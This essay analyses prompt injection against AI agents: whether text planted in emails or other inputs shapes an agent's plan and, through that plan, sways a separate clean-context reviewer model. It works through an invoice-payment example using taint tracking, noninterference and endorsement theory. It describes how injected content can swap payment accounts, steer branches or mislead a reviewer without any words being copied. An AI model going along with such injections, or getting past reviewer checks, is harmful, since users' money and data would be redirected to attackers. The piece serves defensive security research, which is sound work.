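# Whether injected instructions survive in an AI agent's plan and sway a separate reviewer

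## Plans, reviewers and injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools in a loop. An agent that handles someone's email may search the inbox, read messages, and then send replies, file messages or make payments. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and some of that text may contain instructions aimed at the model, which it may follow as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. One precaution is to have a second model, a reviewer, approve or reject what the agent proposes, without seeing the strangers' text. How well this works depends on how much that text still influences the reviewer through the agent's proposal.

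### One stream of text

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and each new token depends on the tokens it has received so far. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the word context for that whole set of tokens. An agent's context keeps growing. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, sets the loop out formally. At step t the context H consists of the user's task T, every earlier action A and every earlier observation O:

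H(t) = (T, A(1)…A(t−1), O(1)…O(t−1))

From this the model produces its next action, which consists of a set of tool calls and, optionally, some text in ordinary language. A tool call is a structured request to other software, such as "pay", with arguments such as an account number and an amount. The software runs the call, the result is added to the context as a new observation, and the model produces another action. The loop stops when an action contains no tool calls. Observations stay in the context unless the designer removes them, so an email that the agent opens at step 3 is still there at step 10.

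Chat software labels messages as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. A template then combines them into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark the roles, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model represents a given token by the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. The model has to infer the difference from the surrounding text. Training makes it better at this but does not guarantee that it will always tell the two apart.

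Other software has such a boundary. A database that uses parameterised queries will never run what a customer types as a surname as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting an equivalent fix for language models, because a model only ever predicts the "next token". The article instead calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own.

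OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attacks to phishing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, whereas earlier ones simply told the model to do something else. An agent that has accepted a plausible false reason may well pass it on to the reviewer, which would make the review less reliable.

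### Why add a reviewer

Many products ask users to approve an agent's actions, but people get tired of being asked. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, count overloaded human approvers as a safety risk in their own right. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they check plans more closely than single commands, although people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security.

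Another option is a runtime monitor, ordinary software that allows or denies each action according to fixed rules. It can reliably enforce a rule such as "never write outside this folder", but it is much worse at judging whether an action makes sense for the task. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that proposes replacing one web address with another after an error. The new address may be the right one, or it may introduce a new and risky source of data, and a syntax check can't easily distinguish the two cases.

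This is why a model is appealing as a reviewer, but one that reads the stranger's email is vulnerable to the same injection as the agent. Xiang and colleagues therefore want the reviewing model to receive a structured record of the proposed change, never the raw outside text, and to answer one narrow question about it. Input restricted in this way is called a clean context.

Google's Chrome browser and Claude Code both use versions of the idea. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that Chrome's reviewer receives only metadata about the proposed action and so "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". This does not rule out indirect poisoning through the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the agent still reads the hostile text, and that an injection that hijacks the agent may get past the reviewer too.

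### An invoice in the inbox

Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice in the inbox. The assistant finds the email, which contains an amount, a due date, a bank account number and a few lines of text. An outsider, not the plumber, wrote some of this. The assistant then proposes a plan to pay 480 pounds to a certain account today, with a note that the payment settles the plumber's invoice and that the account details are current. The reviewer receives the user's request and the plan, but not the email.

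The part of this plan that the outsider could most obviously have shaped is the choice of action. The assistant could have asked the user before paying, or waited until the due date, but something in the email may have made it more likely to pay now.

An attacker can also supply the value that fills an argument, here the account number. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use almost the same case, an invoice that carries an attacker's payment account, and stress that this attack needs no malicious instruction. The assistant does what the user asked, in the right order, but the money goes to the attacker's account. A filter that searches the email for suspicious commands would find nothing.

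The remaining part is the explanation, where "The account details are current" could report a check the assistant made or paraphrase a line in the email. The reviewer can't tell which. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which the claim that an action is authorised passes from one component to the next but the warning that nobody verified it is lost. This can happen without an attacker, because summaries leave out details.

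Anthropic strips the agent's explanations from what its reviewer receives, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. This would remove the note about the account details but not the account number itself. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's tool calls, because hostile text enters through them. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. The reviewer would have the same problem with the plumber's account number. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection.

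### Influence without copied words

Searching the plan for the outsider's text misses a good deal of their influence. Suppose the user's address book holds two accounts for the plumber, an old one and a new one. The email mentions neither number, but something in its wording leads the assistant to choose the old one. Every character of the resulting plan comes from the user's request or address book, even though the email's wording determined where the money went.

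Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, call the propagation of untrusted data explicit if fragments of the data appear in the output, possibly altered, and implicit if the data controls the agent's decision to produce the output but its content does not appear there. In one of their cases, a poisoned search result changes which tool the agent calls. They propose a counterfactual test, which is to remove the suspect text or replace it with something neutral and see whether the agent would still have taken the action. (Since models usually pick their words partly at random, one changed rerun is weak evidence, and a careful tester would want several.) *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, also concludes from recent defences that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone".

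However, influence isn't wrong in itself, since an assistant that pays an invoice has to get the amount from the invoice. Xiang and colleagues consider a rule that the recipient of a payment must come from the user's own words, and note that it would block an honest request to pay a bill whose details are in an email. The same rule doesn't limit the amount, so if the agent looks up a price on the web, a planted instruction there could inflate the payment without breaking the rule. A reviewer needs to catch influence beyond what the task calls for, which is hard to identify without knowing the task.

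### Does it reach the plan, and does it change the decision?

Write u for the user's request, e for the email, p for the plan and d for the reviewer's decision. The agent computes p from u and e, and the reviewer computes d from u and p:

p = Agent(u, e)

d = Reviewer(u, p)

A clean context guarantees only that the email is absent from the second line. The email can still affect d through p. The two questions are whether the email influences the plan and, if so, whether that influence changes the reviewer's decision. If the plan is the same whatever the email contains, the reviewer's weaknesses don't matter for this attack. Otherwise, the outcome depends almost entirely on the reviewer.

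The chance that an attack succeeds is likewise the product of the probability that the plan serves the attacker and the probability that the reviewer approves such a plan. To take invented numbers, if an injection makes one plan in ten serve the attacker and the reviewer approves one in five of those, one attempt in fifty succeeds. It would be a mistake to take the one in five from a test on other bad actions, because plans shaped by an injection may look more or less ordinary than those actions.

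A reviewer can also approve a payment to the outsider without the note having "changed the decision". The note about current account details may have persuaded a reviewer that would otherwise have refused the payment. Or the reviewer may have approved because a payment to the outsider's account looks just like a payment to the plumber's, and it would have approved either. Removing the explanation helps only in the first case. In the second, the reviewer needs to know where the account number came from.

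### When the agent makes its plan

Whether injected instructions can reach an agent's plan depends heavily on when the agent makes it. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and writing an email to a fixed address, with the body left blank. Text hidden in the calendar can't add a step or change the address, but it can still alter the body in any way.

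For the invoice, such a plan would be to open the plumber's latest email, extract the account number and the amount, and pay. The outsider has not influenced these steps or any explanation the agent wrote with them. But a reviewer that approves the plan at the outset is approving a payment to an account nobody has looked at yet. If it checks again just before payment, the account number it sees will have come from the email. The dual-model design, in which one model plans and a separate model without tools reads the email and returns values, has the same problem unless something checks those values.

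"Before reading" also has to cover earlier sessions. In the case Girrens and Wang describe, the agent stores the invoice on Monday and the user asks for payment on Tuesday. If the stored text enters the planner's context, the planner has already read the invoice when it makes Tuesday's plan.

Many agents make or revise their plans after reading, and Xiang and colleagues argue that useful agents often must. An agent that is debugging a program can't know its next step until it has read the error log. Writing out branches in advance ("if this fails, try that") covers only the failures someone foresaw, and an outsider may be able to influence which branch the agent takes. Once the agent replans with the email in its context, the email can influence the action, the arguments and the explanation.

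Often there is no written plan to review. The reviewer gets a single action in the middle of a task, such as a payment of 480 pounds to an account, after the agent may have read a dozen messages. The action is as exposed to injected instructions as a revised plan would be, and the reviewer has less information to judge it by, although some designs also show it the agent's earlier calls.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

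Information-flow theory, which computer scientists developed for ordinary programs, defines influence exactly and gives conditions under which changing one input cannot change a given output. If an agent's design meets those conditions, with injected instructions as the input and the plan as the output, the instructions cannot influence the plan. The theory provides no estimate of how often they do so in designs that don't meet the conditions.

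Machine-checked proofs apply definitions of this kind to formal models of agents. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, notes that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds, whereas a proof can cover every behaviour its threat model allows. However, the proofs have a narrow scope. Dongol's framework excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no plan made before they read the data against which to compare their behaviour. It also excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, so a payment to the wrong account would not by itself count as a failure.

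Benchmarks test agents on staged tasks with planted injections and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate measures how well a defence handles the attacks in the benchmark. Xiang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks use fixed attacks that don't adapt to the defence, and that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark, require the agent to change its plan or permissions mid-task. A good score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a defence protects plans the agent revises after reading new content.

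Some researchers measure how often injected content turns up in what one model passes to another. This helps show how injected content gets into a plan, but counting surviving text misses cases like the two saved accounts, where no text survives. Other experiments study the reviewer's decision, including Hu's controlled comparison, which keeps the action and the claim of authorisation fixed and varies only the information about verification in the accompanying note. Any difference in approvals must therefore come from the note. Hu separately examines how often agents produce misleading notes by passing marked claims through ordinary summarising and memory steps.

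Deployed products come closest to the conditions that matter in practice, but their published results are the hardest to attribute to a particular defense. Claude Code, for example, scans incoming text for injections, uses a model trained to resist them, and adds a reviewer. Outsiders can't tell from the attack success rate alone which of these layers stopped a failed attack.

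## What taint tracking and noninterference say about a plan

In the 1970s, computer scientists developed ways to trace how one piece of data influences another. They mostly wanted to keep secret files on military computers from leaking into unclassified ones, but the same methods can trace an outsider's influence on a payment. The methods also let us state exactly what it would mean for the plumber's email to have no effect on the agent's plan.

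### Labels and how they combine

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) attaches a label to every piece of stored data. The flow relation A → B means that data labelled A may move to a place labelled B. The combining rule A ⊕ B gives the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. A system is secure in this sense if no sequence of operations can move data in a direction the flow relation doesn't permit.

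The invoice needs only two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Trusted data may go anywhere, so T → U is fine, but U → T is not. A result is trusted only if all of its inputs are:

T ⊕ T = T

T ⊕ U = U

U ⊕ U = U

Suppose the email gives a net price of 400 pounds and the assistant adds 20% tax. The total of 480 pounds is untrusted because the net price is untrusted, even though the tax rate is a trusted constant. Programmers usually call the U label taint, and keeping it up to date as a program runs is called taint tracking.

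The rule applies even when one of the two inputs was fine, and Denning defends this strictness with an argument from consistency. If a program could store a + b somewhere but could not store a there, it could get round the restriction by setting b to zero and storing the sum. The combined label therefore has to be at least as restrictive as each input's label.

Denning was concerned with keeping secrets from flowing into public places. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which introduced the Biba model, applied similar reasoning to sabotage. It distinguishes direct sabotage, in which someone overwrites protected data, from indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program uses data or code that a malicious program supplied, such as an invoice with an attacker's account number on it.

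In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) describe integrity as the mirror image of confidentiality, since confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations and integrity keeps it from coming from the wrong sources. They add that a program can also damage integrity by itself, by computing the wrong answer. A T on the payment would mean that no outsider influenced it, but the assistant could still have misread the user's request and paid the electrician.

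### Explicit and implicit flows

If the assistant copies the account number from the email into the payment, the flow is explicit. The number keeps its U label, so a tracker can easily follow it.

An implicit flow arises when a value decides whether some other operation runs. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give a very short example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

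y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

When this finishes, y equals x, although no statement copies x into y. The case of the plumber's two saved accounts works the same way. Written as an ordinary program, it would be:

account := new

if the email asks for the old account then account := old

Both account numbers come from the user's address book, which is trusted (assuming no outsider can edit it). A tracker that followed only copied values would label the result T. To get the right answer it has to add in the label of the condition, which depends on the email:

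label(account) = label(old) ⊕ label(condition) = T ⊕ U = U

Denning describes a machine, designed by J. S. Fenton, that does this while a program runs. It keeps a label for the program's current position, raises that label on entering a conditional, and restores it on leaving. Anything the program writes inside the conditional gets the raised label. The same rule applies to a condition that chooses between two actions. If an untrusted condition determines whether to pay now or ask the user first, the choice to pay is untrusted even if every argument of the payment is trusted.

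### The branch that does not run

Tracking of this sort has a hole, which Fenton found and Denning reproduces. Here is the textbook program with the variables renamed to suit the invoice:

use_new := false; use_old := false

if not (the email asks for the old account) then use_new := true

if not use_new then use_old := true

The tracker raises a label only when an assignment actually runs. The two possible runs go as follows.

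| | The email asks for the old account | The email does not ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| After the first test | use_new is still false, labelled T | use_new is true, labelled U |
| After the second test | use_old is true, labelled T | use_old is still false, labelled T |

In both runs, use_old ends up matching what the email asked for, and its label is T. When the email asks for the old account, the program skips the first assignment, and that skip carries the information. The tracker has nothing to label when the assignment is skipped, so the second test looks like a decision based on trusted data.

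Fenton, and separately Gat and Saal, proposed a repair that waits until the conditional ends and then undoes any change that raised a label. This closes the leak, but here it would also reset use_new to false every time, so the program would always choose the old account. Denning instead has the compiler analyse the program in advance and insert an instruction that raises the label of use_new whether or not the assignment runs. The compiler can do this because the program's text shows every assignment the branch could make.

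Denning and Denning extend this into a check of the whole program before it runs. They show that no procedure can identify exactly the programs that leak, because it would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). Their checker instead rejects any program whose text contains a forbidden flow, including some harmless ones. For example, it would reject a program with a forbidden assignment that runs only if x is both zero and nonzero, which can never happen.

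The hole still appears in AI agents. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found it in CaMeL, a system in which a privileged model writes code and an interpreter tracks labels as the code runs. In their example, an injected instruction tries to leak information about a customer's bank balance. The code skips an assignment exactly when the balance exceeds a threshold. The variable that the assignment would have changed then keeps its public label, but its unchanged value reveals that the balance is above the threshold.

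In CaMeL, the branch is visible in the code. When a model decides whether to pay now or ask first, a compiler has no program text to check for what else the model might have done. It is safest to assume that everything in the context may have affected the decision. Garby and colleagues give each conversation the combined label of all the messages sent in it. Under Denning's rule, anything the model writes from that conversation needs a label at least as restrictive, so one untrusted email makes all later output untrusted.

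### Noninterference

Judging whether labels are right requires a separate definition of influence. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied the standard one. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see. This holds if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands from that set leaves the second group's output unchanged.

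Sabelfeld and Myers give a version that is easier to apply to a plan. It compares two runs that differ only in the protected input and requires that the observer cannot tell them apart. Let t now stand for all the trusted input, which covers the user's request and the address book, and let u stand for the untrusted input, here the email. The plan satisfies noninterference if, for every t and for any two emails u and u′,

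plan(t, u) = plan(t, u′)

Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test corresponds to letting u′ be an empty inbox. The two versions are equivalent, because if every email leads to the same plan as an empty inbox, then all emails lead to the same plan.

Language models usually sample their output, so the same email can lead to different plans on different runs. Equality between two single plans is then the wrong test. As Garby and colleagues note, the guarantee has to be probabilistic, which means that the two emails must give every possible plan p the same probability:

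P(plan = p | t, u) = P(plan = p | t, u′)

Suppose the assistant picks the old account 1% of the time after an ordinary email and 3% of the time after a carefully worded one. Nearly every pair of runs would produce the same plan, but noninterference fails. Sabelfeld and Myers warn that such probabilistic channels are dangerous when an attacker can run the computation repeatedly. An attacker can easily do that here by sending more emails. These channels are also hard to find by testing, because telling 1% from 3% with reasonable confidence takes several hundred runs with each email, and noninterference has to hold for every email anyone could write.

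### From the plan to the reviewer's decision

A plan-then-execute agent writes its plan before it opens the email, so the plan is some function f of t alone. It follows that

plan(t, u) = f(t) = plan(t, u′)

and noninterference holds however gullible the model is. If the model samples, the probabilities depend only on t and the same argument goes through.

The result covers only what the agent has decided by that point, so a payment still fails the test if the agent later takes the account number from the email. Anything the agent remembers from untrusted content in earlier sessions also belongs in u, not t.

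An agent that plans after reading computes some function g(t, u), and it satisfies noninterference only if g gives the same result for every u. An ordinary program could do this by opening the email, marking it as read, and then paying a fixed sum to a saved account without using anything the email contained. But an agent that pays invoices is supposed to take the amount from the invoice, so its plan has to vary with u. Even when the task doesn't need the email, a language model may still respond to it, and identical plans from a few runs are weak evidence that it didn't.

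Denning and Denning call a flow indirect when it passes through an intermediate value. If a program computes z from x and then y from z, x can affect y even though the second step never receives x. Similarly, taking the email out of the reviewer's context removes the direct flow from the email to the reviewer's decision but leaves the indirect flow through the plan.

Denning gives an example even closer to an agent and its reviewer. She splits the skipped-branch program between two processes that run in sequence. The first reads the protected value and either sets a shared variable or leaves it alone. The second reads only the shared variable but still ends up with the protected value, under the wrong label, because the system discarded the first process's label when that process ended. An agent creates the same gap when it hands over a plan with no record of what it had read before writing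 it.

The reviewer's decision (or the probability of each decision) can't depend on the email if the plan is the same for every email and the reviewer receives nothing else that the email could have affected, including timing information. A reviewer that knew how long the agent had spent on the task might learn something about what the agent had read, and Denning and Denning's guarantee doesn't cover channels such as a program's running time.

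### Influence is not control

A plan can fail the noninterference test even if no attacker has ever manipulated the agent. A single pair of emails that lead to different plans is enough for a failure. Two honest invoices, one for 480 pounds and one for 520, meet that condition, so every agent that pays the invoiced amount violates noninterference.

An injected instruction can also change the plan without affecting the reviewer's decision. For example, a reviewer that checks only a payment's recipient won't react to a change in the amount. Goguen and Meseguer make a roughly similar criticism of flow analysis, arguing that it chains together every flow that might occur and so produces many cases that can't happen but that someone still has to analyse. Their definition of noninterference doesn't assume that if A can influence B and B can influence C, then A can influence C.

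It isn't clear that the reviewer's decision should be independent of the email. Suppose an honest email leads to a payment to the plumber, which the reviewer approves, and a hostile one leads to a payment to a stranger, which it refuses. The reviewer decides correctly both times, but its decision changes with the email, so noninterference fails. A reviewer that approved everything would satisfy noninterference. Noninterference is therefore a poor target for the reviewer, although it remains a good one for the plan.

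The attack succeeds if some email u exists for which plan(t, u) serves the attacker and the reviewer approves it. If the plan satisfies noninterference, no email can turn a good plan into a bad one, so the attack fails before the plan reaches the reviewer. If the plan doesn't satisfy it, such an email may exist, but the classical theory can't estimate how hard it would be to find. An attacker who can change only the date of a payment and one who can choose its recipient both count as interfering.

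Similarly, a taint mark on the account number shows that an outsider may have chosen the number, but not whether the number is wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates influence from support because a tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it.

### Over-tainting

MITRE's low-water mark policy applies the combining rule to everything a process reads. Each process has an integrity level, which drops to the lowest level of anything it has read so far, and the process may modify only data at or below its current level. MITRE proves that under this policy no chain of reads and writes can carry information from a lower level to a higher one, which stops indirect sabotage.

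An assistant under this policy might open a newsletter in the morning and drop to U. In the afternoon, the user asks it to pay 480 pounds to the plumber's saved account. Everything in that payment comes from the user or the address book, but the policy labels it U because the newsletter is still in the assistant's context. If the bank's interface accepts only trusted payments, the assistant can't pay anybody for the rest of the session. This is over-tainting, which means marking something untrusted when the untrusted data had no effect on it.

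MITRE acknowledged in its report that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a process can lock itself out of data it needs and can recover only by starting afresh. In a variant where stored data also loses integrity, careless processes eventually reduce everything to the lowest integrity level. Sabelfeld and Myers call the gradual spread of restrictive labels "label creep" and consider it bad enough to make run-time labelling too restrictive for general use.

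One alternative in the report is a strict integrity policy, which prevents a process from reading anything below its own level. This would keep the plan trusted but stop the agent from opening the invoice. The report's ring policy lets a process read anything and keep its level, and relies on the program to check what it reads. For an agent, this means trusting the model to resist injections. Another variant blocks nothing but records, for each item, the lowest level of data that could have gone into it. MITRE notes that a detailed trace of what the process used would make this record more precise. This variant seems to suit a reviewer best, because the reviewer could consider the record without having to refuse every tainted plan.

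Ordinary programs can limit over-tainting in a way that language models mostly cannot. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that a compiler can lower the label again after a conditional ends, because the next statement runs whichever branch the program took. If the program archives the email after choosing an account, the archiving step is trusted. In a model, the email's influence has no comparable end point, because the email stays in the context until someone removes it. Garby and colleagues therefore provide operations that clear a conversation or run one step in a temporary copy of it. Many systems also allow controlled exceptions that let chosen data count as trusted again.

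### How far to track implicit flows

Much over-tainting comes from implicit flows, and researchers disagree about whether tracking them is worthwhile. In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2008) measured the trade-off by running a checker called JLift on Java authentication and cryptography code, with passwords and keys labelled secret and output channels labelled public. JLift raised 887 alarms, 870 of them about implicit flows. Of those 870, 145 pointed to real leaks and 725 were false alarms. The other 17 alarms all pointed to real leaks.

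A checker that followed only explicit flows would therefore have raised 17 alarms, all correct, but missed almost nine in ten real leaks. When a checker followed both kinds of flow, about four in five of its alarms were false. King and colleagues trace most of the false alarms to exceptions, errors that can interrupt a program at almost any line. If a checker has to assume that a secret might cause a line to fail, it must also assume that reaching the next line reveals something about the secret. This suggests that better exception handling would remove many of the false alarms. Even so, the tools that had succeeded on real software, such as the taint modes in Perl and Ruby, concentrated on explicit flows.

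FIDES, an agent system with built-in labels, treats secrets similarly. According to Garby and colleagues, it deliberately does not track secrets through control flow that depends on data. They accept this choice as defensible but object that nobody looking at a particular run can tell a harmless release from a leak.

Ignoring implicit flows is fairly reasonable when the programmer is honest, because honest programmers rarely use branches to smuggle data. It is much harder to justify for an agent that reads strangers' emails, because a stranger can influence the branching, and a successful injection often works by changing what the agent decides to do. A tracker that followed only copied values would mark the payment to the plumber's old account as trusted, and a reviewer that relied on the mark would be worse off than one with no mark. But a tracker that followed every implicit flow through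 a language model would mark everything the agent did after the first email as untrusted, and a reviewer learns little from a mark that every plan carries. A useful compromise has to estimate which parts of the context actually affected the plan, and the classical rules for combining labels provide no way to do that.

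## Declassification and endorsement as controlled exceptions

When a label blocks something a system needs to do, the usual remedy is to let a programmer override the label at a chosen point. Most useful software needs at least one such override. A login page has to tell whoever is typing whether the password was right, and even "wrong password" rules out one guess. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) gives two more examples: publishing the average of a secret list of salaries, and selling information that stays secret until the buyer has paid. Noninterference forbids all three, just as it forbids paying the amount on an invoice.

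### Secrecy and trust

Declassification releases data to people whom its label would otherwise exclude. Endorsement, as *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines it, treats data as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Neither operation changes the data. The assistant needs a declassification to tell the plumber the user's bank balance, and an endorsement to pay into an account number from the plumber's email.

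Approving the disclosure of one piece of data, such as showing a plumber an account balance, doesn't establish that another, such as an account number, can be trusted. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds this separation into the software that runs an agent. A person can approve sending one sensitive item to one recipient, but that approval can't satisfy the separate check on whether the data is trustworthy enough for the operation. LLMbda, the agent language from Garby and colleagues, likewise has an explicit endorse operation that leaves its secrecy guarantee intact.

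A reviewer that approves a plan shaped by untrusted content acts as an endorser. Under the combining rule, a plan the assistant writes after reading the email is labeled U. If the bank's interface accepts only T, the assistant can't make the payment on its own. The payment goes through once the reviewer approves the plan, so the approval has the same effect as an endorse statement.

The theorems below are about programs in small formal languages, where every value has a label and every exception is a marked statement. Applying them to language models is an interpretation, and they don't predict how well a model will judge a payment. They are useful here because researchers have spent years finding ways for endorsement to go wrong in programs much simpler than an agent.

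### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification policies by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They suggest that the same four questions apply to endorsement.

For secrets, the "what" can be exact. A program reveals no more than whether a secret number is odd or even if, for all m and n,

m mod 2 = n mod 2 implies output(m) = output(n)

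A reviewer's answer of "approve" is much vaguer, because it could endorse the account number, the amount, the date or the claim that the account details are current. It might permit only a single payment of 480 pounds to this account, or it might confirm that the account belongs to the plumber. In the second case, the assistant may save the account in the address book, where it would count as trusted when the next invoice arrives.

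A limit on "what" is released can fail if the policy doesn't settle "who" controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that releases at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase without saying who picks them. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and learn all sixteen in four purchases. A reviewer that caps each payment at 500 pounds has a similar weakness if an outsider can influence how many payments the assistant proposes. The money is the user's, so the reviewer makes the exception on the user's behalf. If a sentence from the email helps persuade the reviewer to approve, the outsider has shared in that decision.

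"Where" covers both the place in the code and the route between labels. A policy can let data flow from the email to the reviewer and from the reviewer to the bank, but never directly from the email to the bank. Most people who put a reviewer in front of a payment tool presumably have this kind of policy in mind. It works only if every way of moving the money goes through the reviewer.

The timing of approval matters because an early approval, as with a plan-then-execute agent, may cover an account number that nobody has seen. Sabelfeld and Sands's example of a sensible "when" is to trust data only after verifying its digital signature. Approval just before payment is better, provided the number can't change afterwards. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a single-use authorisation tied to the tool, the payee, the amount and the time, so changing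 the payee voids it. Zhang's one-time releases of secret data similarly specify the sender, the recipient, the content and the exact versions of its sources. They also leave the original labels in place, so permission for one use doesn't extend to the next.

Sabelfeld and Sands add non-occlusion, the principle that an exception must not hide other violations. They illustrate it with a naive policy that accepts any visible difference between two runs as long as one of them executed a declassify statement. That policy would accept every leak in a run that contains one legitimate release. An audit would make the same mistake if it accepted every payment in a session because the log contained a reviewer's approval.

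### Robust declassification

The question of who controls an exception has the most developed theory. Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification in 2001. As Sabelfeld and Sands state it, if a passive attacker can't tell two secrets apart, no active attacker can either. A passive attacker only watches, and an active one also interferes. Write out(s, w) for what the attacker sees when the secret is s and the attacker's input is w, with w = 0 for an attacker who does nothing. For all s, s′ and w,

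out(s, 0) = out(s′, 0) implies out(s, w) = out(s′, w)

*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a one-line program that an attacker can cause to leak a secret. The program publishes u × s, where s is secret and u is an untrusted number that starts at zero. A watcher sees zero whatever the secret is, but an attacker who sets u to 1 sees s. An assistant that includes the user's bank balance in its reply only if the email contains a request for it has the same flaw.

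Robust declassification accepts any release that attackers can't influence. An assistant that included the balance in every reply would therefore pass, even though that would be a terrible design. Someone still has to decide whether the release is a good idea.

Cecchetti and colleagues compare any two attacks, without singling out the passive one. This takes four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. If the first attack can't distinguish the secrets, the second must not be able to either. This requirement has to exclude what they call inept attacks. Suppose a program uses a secret to choose between two values supplied by the attacker, then publishes the choice. An attacker who makes both values the same learns nothing, while one who makes them different learns the secret. The program was meant to release that information, so the difference comes from a wasted attack,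 not a flaw in the program.

To enforce the condition, their type system requires both the released data and the decision to release it to be free of untrusted influence. Endorsement can require this only of the decision, because the data being endorsed is untrusted by definition.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Earlier type systems with robust declassification put no limit on endorsing secret data. Cecchetti and colleagues show the danger with a password checker that endorses a guess, compares it with the password and releases the result. In the faulty version, the variable holding the guess is labeled secret, so another part of the program can pass in the password itself, and someone who doesn't know the password can log in. Their second example is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't read Alice's bid but can still submit "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses this as Bob's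 own bid, and Bob wins.

In both cases the program endorsed a value that its supposed provider couldn't have read. Transparent endorsement rules this out. Write trusted(s, w) for the trusted results of a run. Setting aside uninteresting secrets (the counterpart of inept attacks), the condition is that for all secrets s, s′ and attacker inputs w, w′,

trusted(s, w) = trusted(s, w′) implies trusted(s′, w) = trusted(s′, w′)

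If two attacks have the same effect on trusted data under one secret, they must have the same effect under any other secret. Secrets therefore don't affect how much an attacker can get endorsed.

Nonmalleable information flow combines the robustness and transparency conditions for programs that both declassify and endorse. It applies the robustness condition only while the two attacks being compared have produced the same trusted values, and the transparency condition only while the two secrets being compared have produced the same public values. Without these restrictions, Cecchetti and colleagues can guarantee robust declassification only for programs that never endorse, and transparent endorsement only for programs that never declassify.

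Under this qualification, endorsed data may legitimately influence later releases. If a reviewer wrongly accepts an outsider's account as the plumber's, the assistant may then send the outsider details of the user's other bills as well as the payment. The condition can still hold, because the disclosure follows from an exception the system has already made.

Kanniwadi and Myers restate all of these properties as limits on what an attacker gains. A program has a given property if every attacker is equivalent to some weaker attacker.

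| Property | What the weaker attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | Read nothing and change nothing |
| Robust declassification | Read public data but change nothing |
| Transparent endorsement | Read nothing, and overwrite untrusted data only with values of their own |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Read public data, and overwrite untrusted data only with values of their own |

Bob's bid fails the last two because "Alice's bid plus one" isn't a value that Bob could supply himself.

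Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that, if a program passes their type checker, an attacker can do no more than someone who supplies values at endorse statements and reads results at declassify statements. This supports the common practice of auditing only the exceptions. For an agent, it would be a good reason to concentrate on the reviewer only if ordinary software tracked every other flow as strictly as their type checker does.

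### What a reviewer would have to satisfy

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest robust endorsement, under which untrusted data must not influence the decision to endorse. Cecchetti and colleagues' typing rule similarly allows an endorsement only at a point that the program reached through trusted control flow. An agent that has read the email can't meet this requirement, because the email may be why it is proposing a payment. The surrounding software could come closer by calling the reviewer after every step, whatever the agent proposes.

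A stricter reading, under which untrusted data may not affect the decision at all, would be as poor a target for the reviewer as noninterference. The correct version of the password checker suggests an alternative. It endorses every guess, right or wrong, and then compares it with a trusted password, so the guess affects the outcome only through a comparison that the programmer chose. A reviewer could likewise check every proposed account number against the user's address book.

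The note saying that the account details are current is different, because it may persuade the reviewer that no check is necessary. With t again standing for the trusted input, let a be the proposed action with its arguments, and n and n′ any two explanations. A reviewer whose decision is robust against explanations would satisfy

P(approve | t, a, n) = P(approve | t, a, n′)

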